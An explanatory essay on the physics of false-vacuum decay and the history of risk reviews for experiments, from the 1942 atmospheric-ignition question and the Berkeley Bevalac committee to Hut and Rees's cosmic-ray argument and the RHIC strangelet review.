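# Turner and Wilczek's 1982 paper on vacuum decay and the origins of risk review for physics experiments

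## What did Turner and Wilczek argue in 1982, and who had worried about such disasters before?

Vacuum decay is a hypothetical event in which empty space passes into a state of lower energy. The change would start at one point, spread at nearly the speed of light and alter the particles that make up all known matter. The physicists Michael Turner and Frank Wilczek introduced the idea to readers of *Nature* in a two-page article, *Is our vacuum metastable?* (1982). A year later, in the same journal, Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a particle accelerator could set one off, and concluded that it could not. The history of how physicists came to review their own experiments for the risk of disaster begins several years before these two papers, although accounts of it often start with them. Those accounts probably also misread the 1982 paper, whose subject was cosmology.

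### More than one vacuum

In quantum field theory, physicists treat particles as ripples in fields that fill all of space. A vacuum is a state in which the fields sit at a minimum of their energy and no particles are present. There may be more than one such minimum. A graph of the energy density of space against the value of a field may have two valleys with a ridge between them. Physicists living in either vacuum could take its minimum as their zero point, treat small oscillations about it as particles, and find that the properties of those particles agree with experiment.

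A vacuum in the higher valley is metastable (many physicists call it a "false vacuum"). In classical physics, it would last forever because the field lacks the energy to climb the ridge. Quantum mechanics allows tunnelling, in which a system appears on the far side of a barrier it could not have climbed.

The field can tunnel in one small region rather than everywhere at once. Coleman (1977), in *Fate of the false vacuum*, compared the process to the boiling of a superheated liquid. Thermal fluctuations keep producing small bubbles of vapour in the liquid, and most of them shrink away. Occasionally one is large enough to grow, and it expands until all the available liquid has turned to vapour. In a metastable vacuum, quantum fluctuations replace the thermal ones, and the bubble contains the lower-energy vacuum. Coleman credited Mikhail Voloshin, Igor Kobzarev and Lev Okun, working in Moscow,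 with the first attempt at a quantitative theory.

Whether a bubble shrinks or grows depends on two amounts of energy. Its wall, where the field has to sit up on the ridge, costs an energy σ for each unit of area. Its interior yields an energy ε for each unit of volume. A bubble of radius R therefore has the energy

E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε.

If σ and ε are both 1, the bubble's energy is about 8.4 at R = 1, 16.8 at R = 2, zero at R = 3 and −67 at R = 4. The energy rises at first because the area term grows faster than the volume term, then falls because the volume term grows faster. It peaks at R = 2σ/ε, where the slope, 8πRσ − 4πR²ε, is zero, and its value there is 16πσ³/3ε². A bubble smaller than 2σ/ε collapses because it would need extra energy to expand, while a larger one keeps expanding because it releases energy as it grows.

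But tunnelling cannot create energy. If the metastable vacuum is assigned zero energy, the bubble that appears in it must also have zero total energy, and the formula above then gives a starting radius of 3σ/ε. Coleman had found this radius by another method, and Coleman and De Luccia (1980) confirmed in *Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay* that it agrees with the energy formula.

The lifetime of such a vacuum depends on how often bubbles form. Coleman wrote the rate, per unit of volume and time, as A·e^(−B/ħ), where ħ is Planck's constant and A and B depend on the theory. When the wall is thin compared with the radius, B = 27π²σ⁴/2ε³ (in units where the speed of light is 1). Because B contains high powers of σ and ε and appears in an exponent, the lifetime is extremely sensitive to both.

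Made-up numbers show how strongly the chance of a bubble depends on ε. Divide space and time into cells one femtometre wide, about the size of a proton, each lasting as long as light needs to cross it. Our past light cone, meaning all the places and times from which a signal at the speed of light could have reached us by now, contains roughly 10¹⁶⁴ of these cells. In units natural to that scale, let σ be 1, ε be 0.5 and A be about 1. The chance of a bubble in any one cell is then about 10⁻⁴⁶³, and the chance that any has formed in our past is below 10⁻²⁹⁸. If ε is 0.8 instead, the same formula gives about 10⁵¹ bubbles in our past, though it is rougher here because the wall is no longer so thin. A metastable vacuum can therefore last many times the present age of the universe or less than a second. The survival of ours so far rules out only the short-lived cases.

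A bubble would typically start out around a femtometre in size, give or take a few orders of magnitude, and its wall would reach close to the speed of light almost at once. Light from the place where it formed would arrive barely ahead of the wall, so, in Coleman's words, "we would have essentially no warning of its approach until its arrival". Coleman also showed that in the thin-wall case all the released energy goes into speeding up the wall, which leaves the space inside empty rather than filled with hot particles, as one might expect.

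Coleman and De Luccia added gravity to the calculation. They assumed that our present vacuum has zero energy density, so the space inside a bubble would have negative energy density. They showed that such a space is unstable, and that the slightest disturbance would make it collapse under its own gravity in microseconds or less. Seen from outside, gravity neither speeds the bubble up nor slows it down, because the positive energy of the wall exactly cancels the negative energy inside. Gravity does make it harder for a bubble to form. The negative energy distorts the geometry so that a bubble encloses less volume for its surface area. If ε is below 6πGσ², where G is Newton's constant, no bubble of any size can reach zero energy, and the vacuum is stable. They thought this effect negligible in any realistic case.

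In 1980, Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia called vacuum decay "the ultimate ecological catastrophe", since it would end chemistry as well as life. They wrote that one might have taken comfort in the thought that the new vacuum could in time sustain "at least some structures capable of knowing joy", but that its gravitational collapse ruled this out.

### The argument of 1982

By 1982 the mechanics of the bubble were known, and Turner and Wilczek asked whether our vacuum is the one of lowest energy. They argued that it need not be, because a metastable vacuum, which eventually decays into one of lower energy, can last far longer than the universe has existed. The energy densities in present laboratories and in astrophysical settings are much smaller than the barriers between vacua, which they wrote leaves us with "no direct sensitivity to the presence of a possibly lower vacuum state". They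 allowed one possible exception, the magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, because monopoles probe field values far from the ordinary ones.

Turner and Wilczek argued that we have our vacuum because the universe ended up in it while expanding and cooling from the hot, dense phase after the big bang, not because it has the lowest energy. This is possible because the energy curve changes with temperature. Okun (2002), in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow*, recalls hearing the idea in 1972 from David Kirzhnits, who had realised that the Higgs field, which gives particles their masses, must have had an average value of zero in the early universe. In outline, the curve has a single valley when the universe is very hot. Others open as it cools, and the field settles into one of them. A deeper valley may open later on the far side of a ridge, when the field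 is already stuck. Coleman had remarked in passing that the cooling universe "might well have settled into a false vacuum instead of a true one". Turner and Wilczek developed that observation into a general account of why we have this vacuum.

In the sentence that people remember from their article, Turner and Wilczek wrote that a bubble of the lower vacuum might appear "without warning" in some part of space and expand at light speed, and that our protons would decay before we knew anything had reached us. WEKU's *If Higgs Boson Calculations Are Right, A Catastrophic 'Bubble' Could End Universe* repeats the line in a 2013 news story, published after the theorist Joseph Lykken had said that the measured mass of the Higgs boson puts our universe at the edge of stability. Lykken offered the reassurance that a bubble that formed tomorrow would most likely form in a very distant galaxy and take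 billions of years to arrive. That is true of future bubbles, but one that formed billions of years ago could be nearly here, which is why Coleman measured the danger over the whole past light cone.

### Who first asked about accelerators?

Turner and Wilczek's abstract does not raise an alarm about particle accelerators, though they sometimes get credit for doing so. It puts the energies in "present" laboratories far below the barrier, which is reassuring, although the word "present" leaves future machines open. Wilczek does not seem to regard the paper as a warning either. In *Selected Publications of Frank Wilczek, with Brief Commentary*, he lists it under "Other Cosmology" without comment, and he mentions catastrophic risk only alongside a report on the Brookhaven collider that he helped write in 2000.

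Hut and Rees did openly ask whether experiments might induce vacuum decay. In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut describes this question as the subject of their paper. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography on the far future of the universe, lists their paper as the first to mention the possibility.

Coleman ended his 1977 paper with a list of open questions, including whether vacuum decay could be induced. In a collision of two particles of very high energy, he wrote, "there might be a non-negligible cross section for the production of a bubble" (a cross section measures how likely a collision is to have a given result). The collision would supply the energy to carry a bubble over the energy barrier that it must tunnel through in spontaneous decay. Coleman asked how one might estimate the cross section but did not offer an answer. He posed the question as a physics problem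 and did not mention accelerators or safety.

Okun says he had the thought in 1974 and it frightened him. In a second memoir, *Physics of vacuum at ITEP and around* (2002), he describes imagining that two particles might collide in some future machine and produce a bubble just large enough to grow. He calmed himself by reasoning that the early universe had been hot and full of violent collisions, so if collisions could make bubbles, they had done so long ago and we already live in the true vacuum. A few months later he told Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had led the design of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Sakharov said such theoretical work should be forbidden. He also rejected the argument from the early universe, on the grounds that nobody had collided two lead nuclei then.

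These are recollections from 2001 of conversations a quarter of a century earlier, and Okun seems to have shared the worry only with his colleagues at the time. The reasoning is still interesting because it already relies on collisions that occur in nature. But it has a weakness besides the one Sakharov found. If the energy curve changes with temperature, as Kirzhnits had shown, then collisions in the hot early universe took place in a different vacuum from ours, and surviving them does not test the cold one we live in. Collisions in the present, cold universe are a much better test, and Hut and Rees later counted those.

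### The bomb and the atmosphere

Fear that an experiment might end the world is older than the theory of vacuum decay. During the planning of the atomic bomb in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The heat from that fusion would trigger more fusion, and the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan and discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Hans Bethe said he "didn't believe it from the first minute" in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. In the interview printed as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he remembers working out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, finding it "just incredibly unlikely",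 and quickly persuading both Teller and Oppenheimer.

Teller still wanted a proper calculation, and at Los Alamos he assigned Emil Konopinski to the problem. They wrote a report with Cloyd Marvin in 1946, a year after the first test, and it stayed secret until 1973. They compared the rate at which fusion heats the air with the rate at which the hot electrons in it lose energy by giving off x-rays, which escape because air at such temperatures lets them through. Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains that the three found the loss to be greater than the gain at every temperature, and that they called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". This ratio shrinks as the temperature rises, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could reach the temperatures where it gets uncomfortably small. In that range the electrons also lose energy by colliding with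 light, which widens the margin again. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

The famous figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 article in *American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Compton. By her account, he had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find nothing in the Los Alamos report to produce such a number. Konopinski and his colleagues did acknowledge a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had allowed for, and they thought further work highly desirable,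 but they put no number on that probability. Nor could the figure come from a safety factor, which is a ratio of two rates and cannot be converted into a probability.

In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the puzzle through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected Buck in public. That seems fair, though silence is weak evidence. Either way, one influential physicist was apparently prepared to accept a risk of that size in wartime, but we can't infer from the figure how likely the disaster was.

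### The Berkeley committee

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had argued from theory alone, but the other early case, at Berkeley, also used astronomical evidence and had a link to vacuum decay. In 1974 Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick published work on fields with two possible vacua, one slightly higher in energy than the other. This work led Okun and his colleagues in Moscow to think about bubbles. It also interested nuclear physicists in America, because Lee and Wick had suggested that a field might take an abnormal value inside a heavy nucleus. Protons and neutrons there would lose most of their mass, forming a dense new kind of nuclear matter, possibly more stable than the ordinary kind.

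Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory was then starting up the Bevalac, two older accelerators joined to fire heavy nuclei into targets at high energy. It seemed the ideal place to search for such matter. Kapusta, who was a graduate student there, recalls in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) the joke about how one would recognise it. The new matter would swallow the atoms around it, grow to a visible size and drop to the floor, where one could weigh it. But it would be too dense for any floor to hold. It would sink to the centre of the Earth and keep growing, and by simple estimates it would destroy the planet in seconds.

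At a meeting at Bear Mountain in 1974, somebody seriously asked, "If this matter could exist, what if it could also grow?" The panel discussed the question briefly and reached no conclusion. Three years later Alfred Goldhaber, a physicist from Stony Brook, mentioned the exchange at a symposium in Berkeley. Bernard Harvey, who ran the laboratory's nuclear science division, decided that the question deserved an answer and recruited a committee of seven, including himself, Lee and the Nobel laureate Luis Alvarez. The committee met for a day and a half in January 1978. By then the Bevalac had been firing light nuclei for more than three years. The open question was about the planned upgrade, which would allow it to fire nuclei as heavy as uranium.

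The members agreed unanimously that the Bevalac would not produce the dangerous matter. They gave two reasons in a one-page position paper (version dated 14 May 1979). First, the matter could grow only if it were more stable than any known nucleus and electrically neutral, because a positive charge would repel the nuclei it would have to absorb. The committee thought it very unlikely that these conditions would all hold. Second, cosmic rays, the fast nuclei that cross space, strike the Moon and other bodies at energies like those of the Bevalac, and "through billions of years, nothing of this kind has happened". This is the cosmic-ray argument, the inference that an experiment is safe because similar collisions have already happened many times in nature. The committee saw no need for special precautions.

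The comparison was a good one for the Bevalac, which fired moving nuclei at stationary ones, just as cosmic rays hit moon rock. But the paper gives no figures for how many cosmic rays are heavy nuclei or how often they hit other heavy nuclei in the rock, so Sakharov's complaint about lead applies here to uranium. The committee was also hardly independent, since four of its seven members came from the Berkeley campus or the laboratory, and Harvey was responsible for the research programme he was judging.

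The laboratory went ahead with the upgrade and accelerated uranium in 1981 and 1982, but almost nobody outside saw the committee's one-page position paper. In 1993, Subal Das Gupta and Gary Westfall wrote in *Physics Today* that physicists had met "behind closed doors" to decide whether to abort the experiments. Kapusta had drafted that passage for them. Because of it, the FBI put Das Gupta and Westfall on a watch list of possible targets for the Unabomber, who was then mailing bombs to scientists. When Kapusta later asked the laboratory director's office for the position paper, the staff found no record of it. He got a copy from a colleague, Arthur Poskanzer, and printed it in 2008, thirty years after the meeting. Hut does not mention the Berkeley committee in his own account of the work with Rees, and the two may well have arrived at the cosmic-ray argument without knowing of its earlier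 use.

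## How did Hut and Rees rule out an accelerator disaster, and how far does their argument reach?

The Berkeley committee had looked for evidence on the Moon and similar bodies. In *How stable is our vacuum?*, Hut and Rees (1983) could use nearly everything in the observable universe, because vacuum decay spreads so fast that a bubble formed anywhere in our past light cone would have reached us by now. We are still here, so none has formed, and every high-energy collision in that region of space and time counts as evidence that such collisions don't trigger vacuum decay.

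Hut and Rees put the number of such tests at about 10⁵, counting only collisions with a centre-of-mass energy of at least 10¹¹ GeV. (A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Centre-of-mass energy is the part of a collision's energy available to make new particles or states.) No accelerator comes near that energy, and they called the chance of one triggering vacuum decay "completely negligible".

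### Why the argument needs two cosmic rays

When a fast particle hits a stationary one, most of its energy cannot go into making new particles, because the debris has to carry the original momentum forward. If a proton of energy E hits a proton at rest, the energy available, called the centre-of-mass energy, is about √(2Em), where m is the proton's mass, 0.94 GeV. For a cosmic-ray proton of 10¹¹ GeV, this is about 4×10⁵ GeV. If two such protons meet head-on, their momenta cancel and the full 2×10¹¹ GeV is available. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at CERN near Geneva, reaches about 1.4×10⁴ GeV.

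Cosmic rays that hit air or moon rock exceed the LHC's collision energy by a factor of about 30, so this comparison would have been enough for any accelerator of the 1980s. But Hut and Rees were also considering future machines. Hut explains that accelerators might pass 10⁶ GeV later this century, and that this is about the most a cosmic ray can deliver when it hits the atmosphere. To reach a collision energy of 10¹¹ GeV by hitting a stationary proton, a cosmic ray would need 5×10²¹ GeV, more than ten billion times the energy of any particle ever detected. Hut and Rees therefore turned to collisions between two cosmic rays in space.

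Such collisions between cosmic rays are extremely rare. Strumia repeated the count with modern data in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023), and his figure for the flux implies about one cosmic ray above 5×10¹⁰ GeV in every cube 33,000 kilometres across. He assumed that the target area for a collision shrinks with the square of the energy. At 10¹¹ GeV, it is more than 10²⁰ times smaller than a proton's, so the count includes only the most direct hits. Over ten billion years, in a volume ten billion light years across, these inputs give roughly 10⁵ collisions at 10¹¹ GeV, in line with what Hut and Rees found. The count falls with the sixth power of the energy, so more than a billion collisions should have happened above 2×10¹⁰ GeV, still over a million times the energy of the LHC.

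The true number is probably far higher. Cosmic rays must be denser near whatever accelerates them, and their collision rate rises with the square of the density. Strumia estimates that this multiplies the count by a factor of 10⁶, if the sources are galaxy-sized regions around giant black holes, to 10⁵⁹, if they are newborn magnetars (neutron stars with extreme magnetic fields). The range is so wide because nobody has identified the sources.

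If N collisions pass without a disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For the 10⁵ natural collisions at 10¹¹ GeV, that limit is three in 100,000, which is too weak to rule out a disaster at a machine that made billions of collisions at that energy. Showing that such a machine was safe would require either counting the extra collisions near the sources or an argument from theory. The problem disappears at the energies of real accelerators, because natural collisions become much more common as energy falls, by a factor of about a million for each tenfold drop near the top of the range.

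### Heavy nuclei

All this concerns collisions between single protons. Sakharov had told Okun in the 1970s that nature might never have collided two lead nuclei, and physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory wanted to do a very similar experiment with gold nuclei. Hut addressed collisions between heavy nuclei in an invited talk at Brookhaven in September 1983, *Is It Safe to Disturb the Vacuum?*, which was published the following year.

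A collision between two large nuclei heats a much larger volume than a proton collision does. Each pair of protons or neutrons meets at a modest energy, but hundreds of quarks collide at once. Since a bubble has to exceed a critical size before it can grow, a larger hot region might conceivably produce a growing bubble even if a smaller, hotter one could not. Hut therefore counted collisions between heavy cosmic rays separately. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues later updated his result in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), to about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei in our past light cone, at 100 GeV or more for each proton or neutron.

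Hut concluded that there was still no reason to worry, but he wanted better data on what the highest-energy cosmic rays are made of. The number of collisions between two heavy nuclei depends on the square of their abundance, so a tenfold error in the abundance becomes a hundredfold error in the count. Even in 1999, Jaffe and colleagues knew of no direct measurement of nuclei much heavier than iron above 10 GeV per proton or neutron, and they had to extrapolate from lower energies. Starting from 10⁴⁷ iron collisions leaves a lot of room for error. If gold were a million times rarer than iron, the count would fall by a factor of 10¹², and gold's greater mass would reduce it by a further factor of 10 to 100.

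The composition of cosmic rays also affects the proton argument. According to Strumia, data from the largest observatories still don't show whether the most energetic cosmic rays are protons or heavier nuclei. An iron nucleus of 10¹¹ GeV shares its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so each has about 2×10⁹ GeV. A head-on collision between two such particles would reach about 4×10⁹ GeV. That is much less than Hut and Rees claimed, but still more than 200,000 times the LHC's energy.

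### Can a collision start a bubble?

In 1989 the physicist Peter Arnold argued that collisions may be unable to trigger the decay of a metastable vacuum, however energetic they are. If so, the fact that we have survived so many collisions is no evidence that our vacuum is the lowest one.

If particle collisions could trigger vacuum decay, cosmic rays would have triggered it long ago. Hut and Rees could therefore conclude that accelerators are safe without any theory of how bubbles form, as long as the collisions in the machine resemble those in nature.

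Coleman had left the chance of making a bubble in a collision as an open problem, and later calculations have mostly supported Arnold. Energy helps the field over the barrier, but it first has to get from two particles into a smooth, bubble-shaped disturbance of the field, which is itself very improbable. Mikhail Voloshin, whose earlier work on bubbles Coleman had credited, worked out the case of a very thin bubble wall. The probability is suppressed by a factor of e^(−S). He found that a collision could at best reduce S to 16% of its value for spontaneous decay, and that extra energy beyond that point made no difference. If S were 1,000, the chance would rise from about 10⁻⁴³⁴ to 10⁻⁶⁹.

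Realistic bubbles have thick walls, which make collisions much less effective at triggering decay. In *Can Cosmic Ray Catalysed Vacuum Decay Dominate Over Tunnelling?*, Enqvist and McDonald found that collisions matter more than spontaneous decay only if the wall is thinner than about 30% of the bubble's radius. They also thought that earlier estimates of a large effect rested on "somewhat uncertain physical reasoning". In *False Vacuum Decay Induced by Particle Collisions*, Kuznetsov and Tinyakov computed a thick-walled case numerically and found that S fell only to about 80% of its value for spontaneous decay.

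Strumia applied this reasoning to the Higgs field, where physicists now have a concrete reason to suspect a lower vacuum. On current best estimates, the ridge in its energy curve lies at a field value of about 10¹⁰ GeV. Starting a bubble requires pushing the field over that ridge throughout a region large enough to keep growing. This takes only about 500 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a 50-kilogram weight by a metre. But the energy has to take the form of about 1,000 Higgs bosons, the particles of the Higgs field, overlapping in a region far smaller than a proton. A two-particle collision produces that state with a probability of roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Strumia's most generous count of the relevant cosmic-ray collisions is below e¹⁶⁰, so the expected number of bubbles is less than about 10⁻³⁶⁰.

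If he is right, cosmic rays never tested the one process that could do the damage. At these energies, 1,000 cosmic rays have never collided at a single point, and even three-way collisions would have happened only on optimistic assumptions about magnetars. Past cosmic-ray collisions are therefore no evidence that a machine designed to bring 1,000 Higgs bosons together would be safe. In Strumia's simulations, an incoming spherical wave of about that many bosons starts a bubble.

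He calls such machines unrealistic for reasons of physics rather than because of the cosmic-ray record. Firing many beams of protons or electrons at one point would not work, because the hot debris would add a stabilising term to the energy curve. A working machine would need a clean supply of Higgs bosons, perhaps from well over a thousand muon colliders, each with beams more than 100,000 times as energetic as the LHC's. The bosons would have to converge within less than a thousandth of a millimetre, before they decayed. No accelerator laboratory now plans anything like this.

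### The tests nobody could have seen fail

A more philosophical objection to the cosmic-ray argument is that if a collision had triggered vacuum decay in our past light cone, nobody would be here to observe it. Observers will therefore always find that their own vacuum has survived so far, whether such disasters are common or impossible. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that our survival doesn't rule out vacuum decay sterilising a typical neighbourhood of the universe every 10,000 years, because we might just have been extremely lucky. If so, our luck would be about to run out. For some other imagined disasters, we can avoid this survivorship bias by looking at places whose destruction we would have survived. Mercury and Neptune, for example, have not collapsed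 into black holes. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because we would see another planet's destruction only at the moment of our own.

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence in the date when the Earth formed. Suppose vacuum decay strikes a region at random, once in a time τ on average. The region then survives to a time t after the big bang with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, habitable planets that form early are much more likely to last until somebody lives on them. If τ is one billion years, a planet that forms five billion years later than another is about 150 times less likely to survive to the same age. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early.

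But the Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the big bang. Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date, multiplied it by the survival probability and calculated how often an observer would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. They concluded that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, 1.6 billion at 99% and 1.1 billion at 99.9%. The time intelligent life takes to evolve doesn't affect the result, because the delay reduces the chances of early and late planets by the same factor.

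To apply the natural limit to accelerators, they used the Brookhaven review's claim that natural events would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider. Combined with a natural rate of at most one per billion years, this puts the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. That figure is an upper limit on the probability of a disaster, not an estimate of the probability itself. For vacuum decay, the factor of 1,000 is very cautious, given how many natural collisions there have been.

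The calculation assumes that the rate of disasters has been roughly constant, and it depends on a model of planet formation that Tegmark and Bostrom thought could be off by about 20%. It also treats us as a random draw from all observers, which is a contested step. The physicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to them that the constraint on spontaneous bubbles should be even tighter because, as our past light cone expands, the chance of having been hit grows faster than they assumed.

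Adrian Kent thought he had found a fundamental error. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), he wrote that frequent disasters would not imply that most civilisations arose earlier than ours. This is correct if disasters strike planets one at a time, because a planet faces no danger before it exists, so a late planet is as likely as an early one to reach a given age. But vacuum decay would destroy the whole region and prevent later planets from forming there, so the objection fails in that case. Kent withdrew the paper after two days. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him for spotting loopholes in their first version, and in the extended one they rely on the Earth's formation date specifically for vacuum decay.

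Their reply seems to rescue the 1983 argument, at least for readers who accept the random draw. The selection effect also matters much less if Strumia's calculation is right, because two-particle collisions would then be harmless for reasons that don't depend on anyone's survival.

### Is our vacuum metastable?

In 1983 the lower vacuum was only a general possibility. Since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists have been able to calculate the shape of the energy curve, assuming that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, holds at energies far beyond any experiment. The curve depends on the quartic coupling, a number that controls how the energy changes at large values of the Higgs field. This number varies with the energy scale, and the heavy top quark lowers it. If it becomes negative, the curve turns downward and eventually falls below the energy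 of our own vacuum.

With current measurements this happens near 10¹⁰ GeV, but a slightly lighter top quark would make the vacuum stable. Baer and Barger (2026) report a threshold of 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*. Bosse, Hiller and colleagues (2026) quote a measured mass of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV in *Constraining the real singlet extension of the SM*. These values favour a metastable vacuum but do not rule out a stable one.

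How strongly the top quark's measured mass suggests that the vacuum is not stable depends on how the mass is defined. Hiller, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond*, found that the value inferred from how often collisions produce top quarks would have to be 1.9 standard deviations lower for the vacuum to be stable. Comparing the quark's decay products with simulations gives a more precise value, which would have to be 5.1 standard deviations lower, but its exact relation to the mass in the theory is less clear. For a third definition, with an error of about 1%, a shift of 0.7 standard deviations would be enough.

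A new particle could also make the vacuum comfortably stable. Bosse and colleagues show that a single extra field could be enough if it interacted with the Higgs field at moderate strength. The Standard Model calculation extrapolates to energies about a million times higher than the LHC's, and nobody knows what lies in that range.

Experts disagree about whether our vacuum is metastable. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) wrote to 105 researchers and got 20 replies, mostly from people who had published on vacuum decay. On average they gave a 45.6% chance that it is metastable, but their answers fell into three groups. Seven answered between 70% and 95%, because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Another seven said 10% or less, many because they doubt the model at such energies. Six chose 50%, often to say that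 nobody can know.

The survey also asked for the probability that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably induce the decay of a metastable vacuum. Eleven of the 20 respondents answered zero. Stone and colleagues report a mean of 18.8%, which seems inconsistent with their own breakdown. They count five answers between 90% and 100%, which alone would bring the mean to at least 22.5%. Those five respondents argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. Four of the eleven who answered zero said that if vacuum decay could be induced, it would have happened already. This extends the cosmic-ray argument too far if Strumia is right, because nature has never made the many-particle states that such technology might produce.

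The survey received 20 replies, too few to represent the field, and Stone and colleagues don't claim that it does. Some physicists refused to take part because they feared the press would use the results against existing experiments, and Stone and colleagues suspect the same fear led some respondents to understate the second probability. They stress that the findings don't bear on the safety of existing or planned facilities.

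A forum post of July 2026, *Destroying the universe*, gives one writer's more confident guesses: about 90% that we live in a metastable vacuum, and about 25% that an advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger its decay. The second figure combines 10% for the Higgs field with 16% for instabilities that a theory of quantum gravity might contain. The Higgs figure includes decay triggered by tiny black holes, which might form in collisions at around 10¹⁹ GeV. Some physicists think such black holes would trigger decay, though Strumia disagrees. Cosmic rays are not known to have collided at that energy. The 16% is even more speculative, because the writer knows of nobody who has studied in detail how to trigger such a decay.

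## How did the RHIC and LHC reviews use the argument, and what did critics object?

In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might create a black hole. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to start up the collider, which would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. Frank Wilczek, replying in the same issue, did not think black holes were a credible danger. He added that there was "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, though he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, suggests that Wilczek's afterthought set off the strangelet scare. On 18 July, *The Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

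By the end of the month, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had asked Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek for a report. Wilczek, who had co-written the 1982 paper on metastable vacua, was now helping to judge whether a collider could set off vacuum decay. Marburger asked the four physicists to collect in one document "the arguments that address the safety" of each scenario, which sounds more like a request to argue that the collider was safe than to investigate whether it was.

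### The bound on vacuum decay

Jaffe and colleagues thought vacuum decay would need far more concentrated energy than RHIC could supply. But physicists knew too little about the forces at higher energies to get a firm limit from theory alone, so Jaffe's group turned to the cosmic-ray argument. RHIC would make about 2×10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. Dividing that by the group's count of 10⁴⁷ natural collisions between iron nuclei gives an upper bound of 2×10⁻³⁶ on the risk.

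That bound is for iron, and RHIC would use gold. To convert it, Jaffe and colleagues give a formula for the number of natural collisions between nuclei of mass number A:

N ≈ 10⁴⁷ × (abundance relative to iron)² × (56/A)^2.7 × (100 GeV/E)^3.4,

where E is the energy per proton or neutron. They take gold, together with all other nuclei of similar charge, to be 10⁻⁵ times as abundant as iron. Squaring this removes a factor of 10¹⁰ and gives the bound they print for gold, 2×10⁻²⁶. But they seem to have forgotten the mass factor in their own formula. For gold, (56/197)^2.7 is about 0.034, which leaves roughly 3×10³⁵ natural collisions and a bound of 6×10⁻²⁵, about thirty times weaker. The slip is harmless, since they say that an error of many orders of magnitude would not change the conclusion.

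They also write that the RHIC proposal motivated Hut and Rees's paper, which is probably wrong. *Nature* published it in April 1983, and American nuclear physicists settled on a heavy-ion collider as their next big machine only that summer. The remark fits Hut's talk at Brookhaven in September much better.

### Why strangelets are harder to rule out

Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. Matter with a large share of strange quarks might be more stable, in which case a small lump of it, called a strangelet, could convert the nuclei it touched. A strangelet would be dangerous only if it had a negative charge, because a positive charge would repel nuclei. A negative strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, and the strangelet's charge would become positive. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract the next nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz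 (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

Jaffe and colleagues argued that such a disaster required several unlikely conditions to hold together. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to stop in ordinary matter, and their stable form would have to be negatively charged. The collision would also have to produce such a lump, but it is much too hot for something so loosely bound to survive easily. They compared this to making an ice cube in a furnace.

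They tried to quantify that last step. In earlier experiments, each extra proton or neutron that joined a clump cut the yield by a factor of about 50, and they assumed that each strange quark would cut it by a further factor of 5. A strangelet as heavy as 20 protons with a charge of −1 would contain 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a clump of two, so 18 more have to join, and the yield is 0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²², or about one strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. Over RHIC's lifetime, the chance of producing one is 2×10⁻³⁵. This is an estimate, not a bound, and it assumes that strangelets would form much as ordinary nuclei do.

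The cosmic-ray argument offered a check that relied less on theory. Over five billion years, iron nuclei have hit iron in the lunar soil about 10²⁸ times at or above the energies of Brookhaven's older accelerator, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. But unlike a vacuum bubble, a strangelet would do harm only if it came to rest intact in something it could absorb.

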